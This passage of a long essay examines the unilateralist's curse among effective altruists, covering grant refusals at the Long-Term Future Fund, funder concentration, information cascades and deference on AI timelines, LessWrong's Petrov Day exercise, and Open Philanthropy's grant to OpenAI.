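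Surgeons train in much the same way, and this approach makes sense where experience improves judgement. But 80,000 Hours also warns that experts in many fields predict barely better than chance, and people in a fragile field rarely find out whether they were right. Three years in such a field may teach a newcomer what senior people believe, but not whether they are correct.

80,000 Hours uses Semmelweis, one of Hornbein's heroes, as a cautionary example. It suggests that hospitals might have adopted handwashing sooner if he had communicated more clearly and got on better with his colleagues. That may be useful advice for people in his position, but his colleagues needed advice at least as much as he did, since the hospital gave up handwashing even though infections had plummeted on his unit.

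Since 2018, 80,000 Hours has made the collapse of FTX its main example of one person's failure damaging a whole movement, and has added an exception for emergencies such as COVID-19, when people couldn't spend a year training first. The 2018 opening gave a problem's importance and neglect as reasons for care, and the current one adds the reader's own influence. 80,000 Hours now expects caution from powerful people as well as beginners, and advises successful leaders to seek out colleagues who will stand up to them and to set up structures that limit the role of their own judgement.

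80,000 Hours expects cautious people, who need the warning least, to be the most likely to take it to heart. Dalton and Vollmer (2018) raised a similar worry in a talk given the same month, *How to avoid accidentally having a negative impact with your project*. They gave the curse as one reason why a project's hidden effects might more often be bad than good, but they also told the audience that people easily reduce this subject to "don't do projects", which was not what they meant.

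Some people had evidently heard it that way. In a December 2019 post about managing risk in policy work, Samuel Hilton wrote that he had met researchers who were afraid to make policy suggestions and funders who were highly averse to paying for policy work. He had also met people with no experience who were planning campaigns that could do harm. He told researchers to make their suggestions and not to worry much, because officials hear from so many people that they are unlikely to act on a stray idea. He thought campaigners who had politicians' attention should decide in groups and follow neither the most cautious member nor the boldest. *Accidental harm*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, lists his post together with Wiblin and Lempel's article.

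### Refusals at the Long-Term Future Fund

Career advice can only discourage someone, but a funder can leave her without a salary. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, of $5,000 to $200,000 according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), mostly to individuals and new projects. In August 2022, Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2022), discussed the fund in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*. The fund had invited applications for policy work, but as far as he could tell it almost never paid for any. He knew of five applicants that looked competent to him and that the fund had refused: one from an established think tank, three groups that wanted to start think tanks and one group that planned a mass campaign.

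Several applicants told Hilton what feedback they had received. In his paraphrase, fund managers saw high downside risks but could not say what they were, or wanted to fund a project but had to respect a veto from someone they could not name. Applicants can't respond to objections that nobody will explain to them. Another worry was that a project might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the fund stopped liking it. But Hilton was reporting other people's recollections, and he called his evidence circumstantial.

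Asya Bergal, who ran the fund, confirmed much of it. She applied a much higher standard to projects that dealt with policymakers than to policy research, and she could think of three such grants in the previous year, two of them for new projects. She sometimes withheld what an informant had said about an applicant to protect the informant's privacy. She worried that a project might promote a bad policy, turn an issue into a party-political fight, make everyone who cares about the long-term future look incompetent, or keep better advocates away by occupying the space.

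Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several effective altruist funders, replied that they overrate these dangers because a bad policy has to get past lobbyists, officials and rival advocates before it becomes law. He also cited Carrick Flynn's run for Congress that year, which had the support of very large Democratic donors. Moss thought this was one of the riskiest things the movement had ever tried, yet it had not turned concern for the long-term future into a partisan cause. One defeat in a primary is weak evidence, as Moss partly acknowledged, because few Republicans had any reason to pay attention.

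Bergal agreed that most grants were unlikely to result in bad laws or partisan fights. She still thought that inept advocates could use up a policymaker's patience, and that new projects did deter others. But she disagreed with Moss mainly about the benefits. None of the refused projects she remembered had seemed likely to do a huge amount of good, so even a modest risk counted against them. If that is typical, many refusals that applicants attributed to fear of harm had as much to do with low expectations of benefit.

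The fund's procedure is also less conservative than Hilton feared. In *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the managers described choosing grants by independent votes and discussion. By 2022, according to Oliver Habryka, another manager, they generally funded a project if at least one of them was excited about it. That rule recreates the curse inside the fund, because at least one of four managers would support a project worth −1 half the time.

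Habryka said, however, that on policy and biology the managers usually consulted one or two outside experts and probably dropped the project if an expert disliked it. If the expert is as accurate as the managers and makes independent errors, one check would reduce the chance of funding the harmful project from 50% to 8%, while a project worth +1 would still get funding 84% of the time. A second expert would reduce these figures to about 1% and 71%. So the first check is well worth making, but each further one prevents less harm and makes the fund reject more good projects.

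*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) gives the fullest account of what the fund turns down. Linch, who evaluated grants there, disguised the cases to protect applicants. Most involved doubts about quality. For example, one academic's supposedly new line of research was common in that subfield, and a previous grantee had produced nothing and offered no explanation. A few cases were closer to downside risk. In one, another funder had warned that someone who wanted to work in a sensitive field was seriously incompetent. Linch also thought some applicants had shown too little integrity, and gave plagiarism and faked data as examples of evidence that would count against an applicant.

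The list can't show how often fear of harm decides a case, because Linch chose some examples for their relevance to that fear. Linch said that most of the fund's refusals happen because it doesn't expect enough benefit for the money. The curse has little bearing on those decisions, since it concerns actions that do harm.

In one case, Linch noticed some worrying signs in an applicant's history and was still looking into them when another funder made the grant. Linch later became fairly sure that none of the worries had come true, and cited the case as an example of how much harm too much caution can do.

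Funders can make such warnings easier to dispute by naming the harms they fear. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund says it tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of serious harm, and mentions work that could speed up AI or make dangerous AI look safe. An applicant can then at least argue that her project would do neither.

### One funder or many

Suppose a project needs only one backer, and each funder approves it if they estimate its value to be above zero. The results depend heavily on how many funders there are.

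| Independent funders | Project worth −1 gets money | Project worth +1 gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97% |
| 5 | 58% | nearly 100% |
| 15 | 93% | nearly 100% |

A single dominant funder therefore already suppresses the curse, even if nobody urges applicants to show restraint. But the funder's mistakes are also final. In the model, 16% of projects worth +1 never start because the funder underrates them.

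Effective altruists noticed this early. In the comments on *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017), Kerry, who wrote the post, said that centralised funding helps prevent the curse, but worried that a project would be dead if the new funds refused it. A project fundraiser had already complained that donors were handing their decisions to these funds, which left "no other donors to appeal to".

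*Hits or misses based giving* quotes a statement by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, that it tolerates philanthropic "risk" and will sometimes bet against conventional wisdom and some expert opinion. By "risk" it mainly meant the chance that a project would achieve nothing. A funder can accept many failures of that kind and still refuse anything that might do harm.

In *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (2024), Sempere estimated that Open Philanthropy directed "something like 90%" of the movement's funding. He based this rough guess on 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave about $450 million. He doubted that all other donors together had given more than $45 million that year. The next-largest donor he mentioned, Jaan Tallinn, gave $23 million in 2021. Tallinn donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the funders Hilton advised rejected policy applicants to try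 next.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the renamed organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* adds that it more than doubled the money it moved from donors other than its founders. This makes Coefficient Giving less dependent on one family, but if those donors all follow the same staff's recommendations, an applicant still has only one set of people to convince.

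Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, says that Coefficient Giving almost always gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as any other funder, and that many of its grantees could not replace its funding if it left. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He argues that new fortunes from AI offer a rare chance to change this. Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and manages his own fund, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

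The model only partly supports his title. If good and bad projects are equally common and equally important, a second funder raises the chances of both by 13 percentage points, so two funders do exactly as well as one, and three do worse. But if good projects are twice as common as bad ones, two funders do better than one or three. The case for more funders thus depends on how many of the projects that reach them would do harm, which nobody has measured.

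Lewars takes the curse seriously but thinks it is manageable because the available money could support fewer than fifteen large rival funders. That limit is not very reassuring, since there is a 93% chance that at least one of fifteen funders acting separately would back a project worth −1. His better argument is that funders who compare notes hardly act unilaterally, while a lone funder "can never be talked down".

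Comparing notes also has drawbacks. By August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and a team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes fairly regularly for about a year. A commenter on Linch's post objected that if a criticism was too subjective to publish, funders shouldn't share it privately, where the applicant can't reply. Funders who rely on one another's impressions also start to make the same mistakes. They may already have a lot in common. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the field's close ties to its major donors and mention the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

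### Regranting

Another remedy is regranting, in which a funder gives several people their own budgets and lets them choose projects. Sempere points out that Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy and helped design the FTX Future Fund around regranting by independent experts instead of a hierarchy of grant-makers. Manifund, a platform where all grants are public, still uses regrantors, who decide independently and can pay within days.

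Regranting protects unusual projects from one committee's errors, but it also reintroduces the unilateralist's curse. With 20 independent regrantors, a project worth −1 would find a backer 97% of the time. Small budgets limit the damage, and publicity lets other people object, though they have only a few days to do so. Austin, from Manifund, said that Manifund had consulted other funders on only about two of its first 20 or so grants.

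Austin defended this approach by comparing it to investing in start-ups, where one huge success pays for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman replied that a start-up investor can lose only the money invested, while a charitable funder might do further harm by funding a clumsy advocate or someone careless with dangerous information. Austin accepted this but thought the answer depended on the numbers. If 100 projects include one worth +1,000 and four worth −100, and the rest do nothing, funding them all gains 600. If two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, funding them all loses 1,000, and careful screening becomes much more important. His intuition was that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm. That seems right for most technical research, but less obviously so for lobbying or work with dangerous biological information.

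### Whether the curse applies to donations

One commenter on the 2017 *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* denied that the curse applies to donations. In the original model, one person acting alone produces the full effect, and others who take the same step add nothing. Donations, however, add up, and a project can receive any amount, so the commenter thought donors were as likely to give too little as too much.

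Another commenter replied with an example. Suppose donors can easily see that one charity produces one unit of good per dollar. A hundred others produce a tenth of a unit, but they are hard to evaluate, and each donor's estimates of them contain large independent errors. Many donors will rate at least one of the hundred above the best charity and give to it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale, about 66% of donors will do this. They would do better if they pooled their information.

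The first commenter correctly answered that this is a different problem, the optimizer's curse. It affects even a single donor choosing among many options, because she has probably overrated the one that looks best.

But the objection goes too far, because a donor who thinks a project is harmful can withhold her own money but can't cancel anyone else's. Suppose each donor gives in proportion to the good she expects and gives nothing if she expects harm. With the usual errors, a project worth −1 will raise about 8% as much on average as one worth +1, however many donors there are. This bias is far milder than the original curse. But the curse is almost as strong as in the original case when a small sum is enough to start something harmful, which is often the situation of a fund that makes $50,000 grants to new projects. It matters much less when a large, existing charity wants to expand.

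### What funders can say in their defence

Some well-meant projects have done lasting damage. In its early days, 80,000 Hours won easy publicity by promoting taking a highly paid job to donate, and many people still think this is its main recommendation, despite several corrections. *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* makes the same point about policy, where early ways of framing an issue are "sticky" and hard to replace. FTX did far more harm, but it is a poor argument for refusing small grants, because its founder was rich enough to act without one.

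Funders can also argue that declining to fund a project doesn't forbid it. Many of the refused projects behind Linch's examples later got money elsewhere, as did one of the groups Hilton knew. But one funder's refusal can discourage others. Dawn Drescher, a founder of a platform for funding AI safety work, had heard of funders who reasoned that if the Long-Term Future Fund hadn't supported a project in its area, something was probably wrong with it. Linch described the opposite mistake, in which several donors backed projects because they were confident that the fund would do so, when it had already refused some of them.

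Nobody can tell how much good the refusals have prevented. If a funder pays for a harmful project, people may eventually see the harm, but a good project that never starts leaves no record. Moss complained that funders almost never assess the risk of not acting, and they have little evidence to go on when they try. The best available evidence would come from projects that one funder refused and another supported. A fund that followed all the projects it refused and others supported could estimate how often its warnings came true, but it would still learn nothing about the applicants who found no other backer or the people who read the advice and never applied.

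## Deference among effective altruists and rationalists

A newcomer who gives up a project after a warning may be relying on a judgement that the person who warned her also took from someone else. Cotton-Barratt (2022) distinguishes two reasons for going along with other people in *Deferring*. A patient defers in belief when she adopts a doctor's opinion because she thinks the doctor knows better. An employee defers only in action when she puts up a fire alarm where her boss wants it because he is her boss, even if she still thinks it belongs on another wall.

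Bostrom and colleagues ask people to defer in how they act, but their remedy becomes much less reliable if even a few people also defer in what they believe. If 15 scientists are each right 75% of the time and judge separately, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. If five of them copy a sixth, who is no better a judge than the rest, the majority is wrong about 17% of the time, because when the sixth is wrong, only two of the other nine need to make the same mistake to produce a wrong majority.

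### How a cascade starts

The five who copy aren't necessarily lazy. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that sensible people who decide one after another can all end up ignoring what they privately know, an outcome they called an informational cascade.

Suppose researchers take turns saying whether a project would do harm. Harmful and harmless projects are equally common, and each researcher has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own impression.

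The first two researchers think the project is harmful and say so. The third's own impression is good, but she can tell that the first two had bad impressions, and hers cancels only one of theirs. She should therefore put the chance of harm at 75%, so she calls the project harmful too. The fourth knows she would have said this whatever her private impression, so he learns nothing from her and faces the same choice she did. From then on, everyone calls the project harmful, whatever their private impression.

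If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two start afresh. With p as the chance that an impression is right, the chance that the line eventually settles on the wrong verdict is

(1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

At p = 75%, the line is wrong 10% of the time, however long it is. A majority of a thousand people who had judged separately would almost never be wrong. Yet each person in the line does better by joining in, because the line is right 90% of the time and her own impression only 75%. The people who later rely on the group are worse off. A newcomer who hears ten researchers in a row condemn her project, and assumes that each judged for herself, will put the odds of harm at 59,049 to 1. The odds are actually 9 to 1, because only the first two verdicts carried any information.

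Cascades also occur in the laboratory. In a comment on a 2022 forum post about deference, Emrik quoted the economists Anderson and Holt, who found that cascades form consistently and that misleading early clues sometimes start a chain of wrong decisions that better clues don't break. Real people probably fall into cascades less often than the theory predicts, since Weizsäcker found that players are too reluctant to abandon their own clues. But his players had clues to rely on, while someone new to a subject may have none and can only repeat what she hears.

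### Whom people follow on AI timelines

That forum post was about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who quoted a date had worked it out themselves. People might be treating one another's dates as independent when the dates all came from the same ten or so people.

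Evan Gaensbauer, a commenter, once traced a chain of deference to its source. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon pass some threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Deferring to him was a good way to get the answer, but the agreement of a dozen people was no stronger evidence than his word alone.

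In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reports a survey that 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered in October 2022. Clarke asked them whom they deferred to most, second most and third most. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who had written a long report forecasting AI based on the computing power of the brain. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, then many less common answers. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the general picture.

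Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky into an "Open Philanthropy cluster" because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. The views of three of the five people respondents named most often were therefore only partly independent of one another, and the cluster was close to the movement's largest funder.

The survey is better evidence of whom people defer to than of how many people defer. Its respondents chose to take part, and they knew that having one's own view carries prestige. A commenter suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" Clarke, who had expected fewer people to name themselves, made a similar point, and suspected that some of the less famous people named were deferring to the famous ones. It is also unclear how much checking makes a borrowed view one's own. Emrik thought that people who believe they are weighing technical reasons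 often use those reasons only as an excuse to trust whoever supplied them. The survey closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it describes a smaller field than today's.

### The case of Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop and popularise the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and his early work led to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2022 he published an essay saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, who had co-written the argument about irreversible decisions five years earlier, thought the essay was frightening people more than it should. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), he argued that people should trust Yudkowsky's estimates no more than those of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

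His evidence was a list of old predictions, which he called cherry-picked. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would improve itself and take over the world with little computing power, whereas modern AI has needed enormous amounts.

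Garfinkel was especially worried about newcomers, who might defer to Yudkowsky directly or pick up his views through "deference cascades". His best evidence that this was happening came in a later comment, where he wrote that the essay on dying with dignity had a large effect despite containing no substantial new arguments, and that he couldn't imagine it having that effect if someone else had written it. That is plausible, but readers may have reacted to the news of a famous person's despair without changing their estimates. In the same comment, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't really defended his main claim. He had shown some of Yudkowsky's bad predictions but had not weighed them against the good ones.

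Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most critics have no embarrassing predictions because they never made any large claims. He thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, but would still follow the general direction of his views more readily than almost anyone else's. He also saw a problem with judging people by their records. Someone who publishes their own untested impressions will look worse than someone who publishes an average of what others think, so people will defer to someone who is already deferring to others.

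Garfinkel answered that a person can be unusually original without giving unusually reliable probabilities. Ngo is right about choosing which ideas to study, and Garfinkel is right about deciding whether to take a drastic step. Someone making that decision needs to know whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 99%, and a pioneer's estimate may be a poor guide. Garfinkel feared that at least one person with very pessimistic views might eventually do something dramatic and harmful. Critics of the curse mostly complain that deference makes people timid, but deferring to an extreme forecast could make them reckless.

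### Agreement in public and doubt in private

In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, about ten effective altruists anonymously published a critique of the movement of more than 20,000 words. They argued that the movement put too much effort into training individuals to reason well and too little into the variety and independence that make a group reason well. They also said that when effective altruists called someone "value-aligned", they usually meant that the person accepted a package of views shared by the leading institutions, including utilitarian ethics and a particular approach to existential risk, not just that the person wanted to do the most good.

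How the ten found one another is more informative than most of their theory. Each had reached most of the criticisms alone before learning in private conversation that others agreed. They said many more people would agree but feared for their careers and funding. Cremer had described the same thing a year earlier. This is worse than the cascade, because the third researcher in the line at least believes what she says, while these people hide their disagreement.

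The critique described an entry in a contest for criticisms of effective altruism that warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as FTX's founder. The entrant used a pseudonym for fear of the consequences and won nothing. A related comment gave specific reasons to distrust the founder, but other users voted it down and the commenter eventually deleted it. The judges weren't necessarily deferring to anybody when they passed over one warning among many entries, though the episode looks damning in hindsight. The ten also chose their own examples and admitted that the pattern they described had exceptions.

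In a comment on Cotton-Barratt's post, Emrik called the movement "surprisingly healthy" as a place for forming beliefs, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that it did well compared with most.

### Petrov Day

On 26 September each year, some rationalists commemorate Stanislav Petrov, who refused to believe a missile warning. LessWrong marked the anniversary with an exercise in restraint. The organiser, Ben Pace, sent selected users secret codes, and anyone who entered one would take down the site's front page for a day.

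In 2019 he sent codes to 125 people, and nobody used one. He wrote in *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) that he would like hundreds of users to leave the button alone every year, "to build up a real tradition of not taking unilateralist action". For 2020 he raised the number to 270, according to *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (2020), and included many more pseudonymous users he had never met. His email said he was trusting them not to destroy the site. Each code was personal, so everyone would know who had used it.

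This time the front page went down, because Chris Leong entered his code after another user, posing as an administrator, told him that several people had to enter theirs to keep the site up. The exercise was meant to teach people not to act alone, but it failed because Leong did what an apparent authority told him.

The two results are weak evidence about whether the users had become less careful. If each holder of a code had an independent 0.5% chance of using it, the site would go down 47% of the time with 125 holders and 74% of the time with 270. One success and one failure is about what one would expect if users were equally careful both times. Some of the 125 may not have read the email in time, which would make the 2019 success less impressive.

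After the failure, one user was deeply disappointed in Leong for treating the button as a game. Others replied that he had never asked to play, and that administrators had no right to stake people's reputations without their consent. A commenter on *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021) objected that Petrov suffered professionally because he refused to do what his superiors expected, yet LessWrong was honouring him by publicly shaming whoever did the unexpected thing.

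Pace had acknowledged part of the problem in a comment, writing that the main difficulty with trying to lift the curse may be that "it's very easy to enforce dangerous conformity". He thought that most people conform too much, but that the few who act alone have done a disproportionate amount of harm. He was unsure which did more harm overall, because the failures that conformity causes often go unnoticed.

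Another weakness of the exercise as training for the curse is that almost everyone agreed that taking the site down would be bad, so there was no honest optimist for the others to restrain. It tested whether people could resist mischief, boredom and trickery. Leaving a button alone probably doesn't prepare a scientist for the much harder decision she faces when she sincerely believes that publishing will save lives.

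### Why slowing AI came up so late

By 2022, people in these communities had been worrying about AI for well over a decade. Most of their plans were for making it safe, and they seldom proposed building it more slowly. In December that year, Katja Grace, who later led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published an essay arguing that they had dismissed the idea too quickly. She thought many of them pictured slowing down as something extreme, like sabotage or a world government. She pointed out that societies have held back many technologies, including human cloning.

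People had reasons for their silence. They worried that if careful developers slowed down, careless ones or China might take the lead, and that campaigning against AI companies could alienate the researchers whose help safety work needed. Many also thought that governments would never agree. Someone could hold all these views after thinking hard, without deferring to anyone. The blogger Scott Alexander still defended a related view in 2026. He argued that if safety-minded people had refused to work at AI companies, the world might have gained a couple of years, but the delay would have been useless because people would also have taken longer to recognize the danger.

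The theory of cascades offers a rough test, because a cascade rests on very little evidence and breaks easily. In the line of researchers, one credible outsider who publicly disagrees is enough to make the next doubter speak her mind. If people had kept quiet about slowing AI because they deferred to others, a single prominent essay could have led them to speak up, and proposals to slow or pause AI did become common within months of Grace's. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before her essay, which gave everyone new evidence about how fast AI was improving and how much the public would care, so people who had honestly disagreed with her also had reason to change their minds.

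Honest disagreement probably explains the leading figures' views better than deference does, but deference may explain why so few others checked those views. Properly answering whether governments would restrain AI takes months of research into politics and history. A young researcher has little reason to do that work if several respected people have already called the idea hopeless, and her silence makes it look even more hopeless.

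### The quarrel of April 2026

The same question caused a public quarrel in April 2026. Rob Bensinger, who had worked at MIRI for 13 years, had said he was only about 55% confident that effective altruism had done more good than harm on AI risk. When asked what the harm was, he said effective altruists had supplied early money and staff to leading AI companies and had also spread two bad habits. He said they based their statements on the likely effect rather than on what they thought, and that they would "opportunistically use Modest Epistemology to dismiss unpalatable views and strategies".

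Modest epistemology means giving your own reasoning little weight against other people's. *Epistemic deference* distinguishes it from plain deference: a modest person averages the views of those around her, while a deferential one may pick a single expert and ignore everyone else. Bensinger's complaint was that people were modest selectively. He attributed three attitudes to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people":

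- AI will soon be vastly superhuman, but a good scientist doesn't speculate about dangers that nobody can observe yet.
- Sceptics must prove that AI can't be made safe, while anyone who hopes for an international agreement must prove that one is possible.
- People who are worried should play it down to keep their influence, because speaking out now would be immodest and would sacrifice option value.

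Schubert and Garfinkel's argument for keeping options open had thus become, in Bensinger's telling, an excuse for saying nothing.

Alexander replied that this was untrue. Apart from FTX's founder, he hadn't seen effective altruists lie or equivocate much, or be particularly shy about their beliefs. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, had publicly put the chance of doom at 50% and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and wished for five or ten more years. Alexander wrote that they didn't believe every plan except a pause was hopeless, which was why they hadn't said so. He also accused MIRI of having helped start the AI race by exciting the wrong investors, and of sabotaging everyone else's strategies.

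Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought both men were confused. He said that parts of Bensinger's description fitted Anthropic's leaders fairly well, but not the people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, such as Karnofsky and Cotra. He said they had been thinking about superhuman AI in detail for years and that he had never felt any pressure from them to play down his own concerns. He suspected that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours talking to them, possibly in his whole life. He also rejected some of Alexander's claims, writing that MIRI had no strategy of undermining effective altruists and that some effective altruists did equivocate about their beliefs.

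Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone runs LessWrong, answered that Shlegeris was defending the wrong people. None of the people Shlegeris listed still worked at Coefficient Giving. Habryka thought Bensinger's description was unfair in places but reasonably accurate about Anthropic's leaders and, as far as he could guess, about the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. By his count, weighted by talent, more than half of the effective altruists working on AI safety were Anthropic employees, and he called employment about the strongest common form of deference. Another commenter doubted the figure, which depends on Habryka's view of who is talented. Habryka also had a grievance, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone.

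Habryka conceded that he had come to think many people just below the leaders held more reasonable views, but that this made surprisingly little difference to what their organisations did. If so, Shlegeris could be right about what the staff believed and Bensinger about how the organisations behaved. The staff would be keeping their own views but deferring in how they acted, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, except that they would be deferring to a few leaders and nobody would be averaging out those leaders' errors.

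The participants offered little evidence beyond their own impressions. Habryka remembered Cotra saying things a few years earlier that resembled parts of Bensinger's caricature, but he didn't produce the quotations. Shlegeris had a chatbot search her writing, and the closest match was a request in the draft of her forecasting report that people not share it widely "in a low bandwidth way". Two years later, Cotra was the person Clarke's respondents followed most often.

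Bensinger apologised for his sloppy wording and for seeming to condemn everyone at Open Philanthropy, though he still thought a culture of caginess had damaged public discussion. Alexander withdrew the claim about MIRI's strategy.

### Thinking alone and acting together

The commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* who advised "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" was trying to keep what is valuable on both sides. People would form their own views of the world and routinely argue against the group, but the group would combine many of those views before doing anything important.

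Cotton-Barratt explains why these communities find the second half hard. Effective altruists admire people who follow their own conscience, so leaders are reluctant to ask for obedience. They still need people to work together, so they rely on social pressure to share the same beliefs. He thinks this coordinates people less well than asking for obedience would, and damages their thinking more. He would prefer more people to take jobs helping with plans they don't fully believe in, and to say so openly. A workshop could likewise announce that it is assuming a nuclear war in 2025 without expecting anyone to predict one.

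This protects people's own beliefs, but it only partly removes the curse. If ten organisations each have obedient staff and a confident leader, ten people are still deciding separately, and each now has more people to carry out a mistake. To avoid this, the leaders would also have to consult one another.

Clarke suggests that anyone who quotes a forecast should say whose it is, which takes little effort. "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" is a good answer, because the listener then knows not to count it as a second opinion. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, gives similar advice and adds that people should grant those they follow "stewardship, not authority". In the line of researchers, the third would say that her own impression was favourable but that she was going along with the first two. The fourth would then have three impressions to work with, and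 the cascade would never start.

Nobody can do this for every question, and some need it less than others. *Deference Culture in EA* calls it sensible to defer to the charity evaluator GiveWell on which malaria charity saves lives reliably, but less so on how to weigh saving a life against raising incomes, where GiveWell is far less sure. Emrik proposed a division of labor in which someone making a high-stakes decision uses every opinion she can get, while an expert whom others follow is slow to adopt her colleagues' views, because her followers need her independent judgment.

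Keeping your own impression separate from your overall judgement is also harder than it sounds. Emrik found that the two tend to mix over time. The larger obstacle is still that speaking can itself be the disputed action. When a researcher at an AI company says publicly that the whole industry should stop, she is also applying political pressure, which her colleagues may believe will do harm. If they ask her to wait until the group agrees, and she does, she can keep thinking unilaterally, but nobody outside will know that she disagrees.

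## Are critics and company founders held to the same standard?

A researcher who stays silent until her colleagues agree may notice that the founders and funders of AI companies did not wait for her agreement. In March 2024, Sempere called this hypocritical. He wrote that if he wants to do something "cool and risky" on his own, he has to beware of the unilateralist's curse and build consensus. Yet Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, funded Anthropic while Anthropic's president was married to Open Philanthropy's chief executive. Sempere also blamed Open Philanthropy for backing economic policies that contributed to high American inflation in 2021.

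He didn't name any leader who had cited the curse against him. The EA Forum user JWS first took him to be accusing Open Philanthropy's staff of deliberate deceit. Another user, Arepo, replied that he was describing large gambles that were inconsistent with the worries Open Philanthropy professed. That kind of double standard doesn't require deceit. 80,000 Hours' advice and the Long-Term Future Fund's refusals show that newcomers hear a lot about caution, so the charge depends mainly on whether founders and funders were held to the same standard.

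### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. Under the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky could encourage alignment research from inside, and the connection would help make worrying about AI respectable. Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people and said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain its full thinking. Its published case didn't discuss whether the money might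 speed up the technology it was worried about.

After OpenAI asked about funding for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership. Its staff then consulted OpenAI's leaders, other AI labs and safety organisations, and their own technical advisers. That is more consultation than Sempere's complaint suggests, but some of the advisers were far from independent. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said it had relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI to be one of the two organisations most worth working with.

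If ties like these raise a person's estimate by half a standard deviation, a single judge with the same normally distributed errors as before would wrongly approve a grant worth −1 about 31% of the time, instead of 16%. A majority of five such judges would approve it 17% of the time, compared with 3% for five neutral ones. Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties, so readers could discount its judgement, but they couldn't tell by how much.

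The case depended on a board seat that did not last. The Amodeis left OpenAI to help found Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky gave up his seat because of the potential conflict of interest. He endorsed Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, to replace him. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Toner later said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. One commenter thought giving Altman the money had been defensible, but that losing the seat "killed all value of this deal".

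Moskovitz has defended the grant on the EA Forum, writing that Karnofsky had made room on the board for concerns about safety, though it is hard to show what any one director changed and the law may keep some of it from becoming public. He put the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is hard to dispute, since OpenAI had announced itself more than a year earlier. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised its next money and created its for-profit company earlier than it did in 2019, or its first donors would have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down and doubted that it had sped it up.

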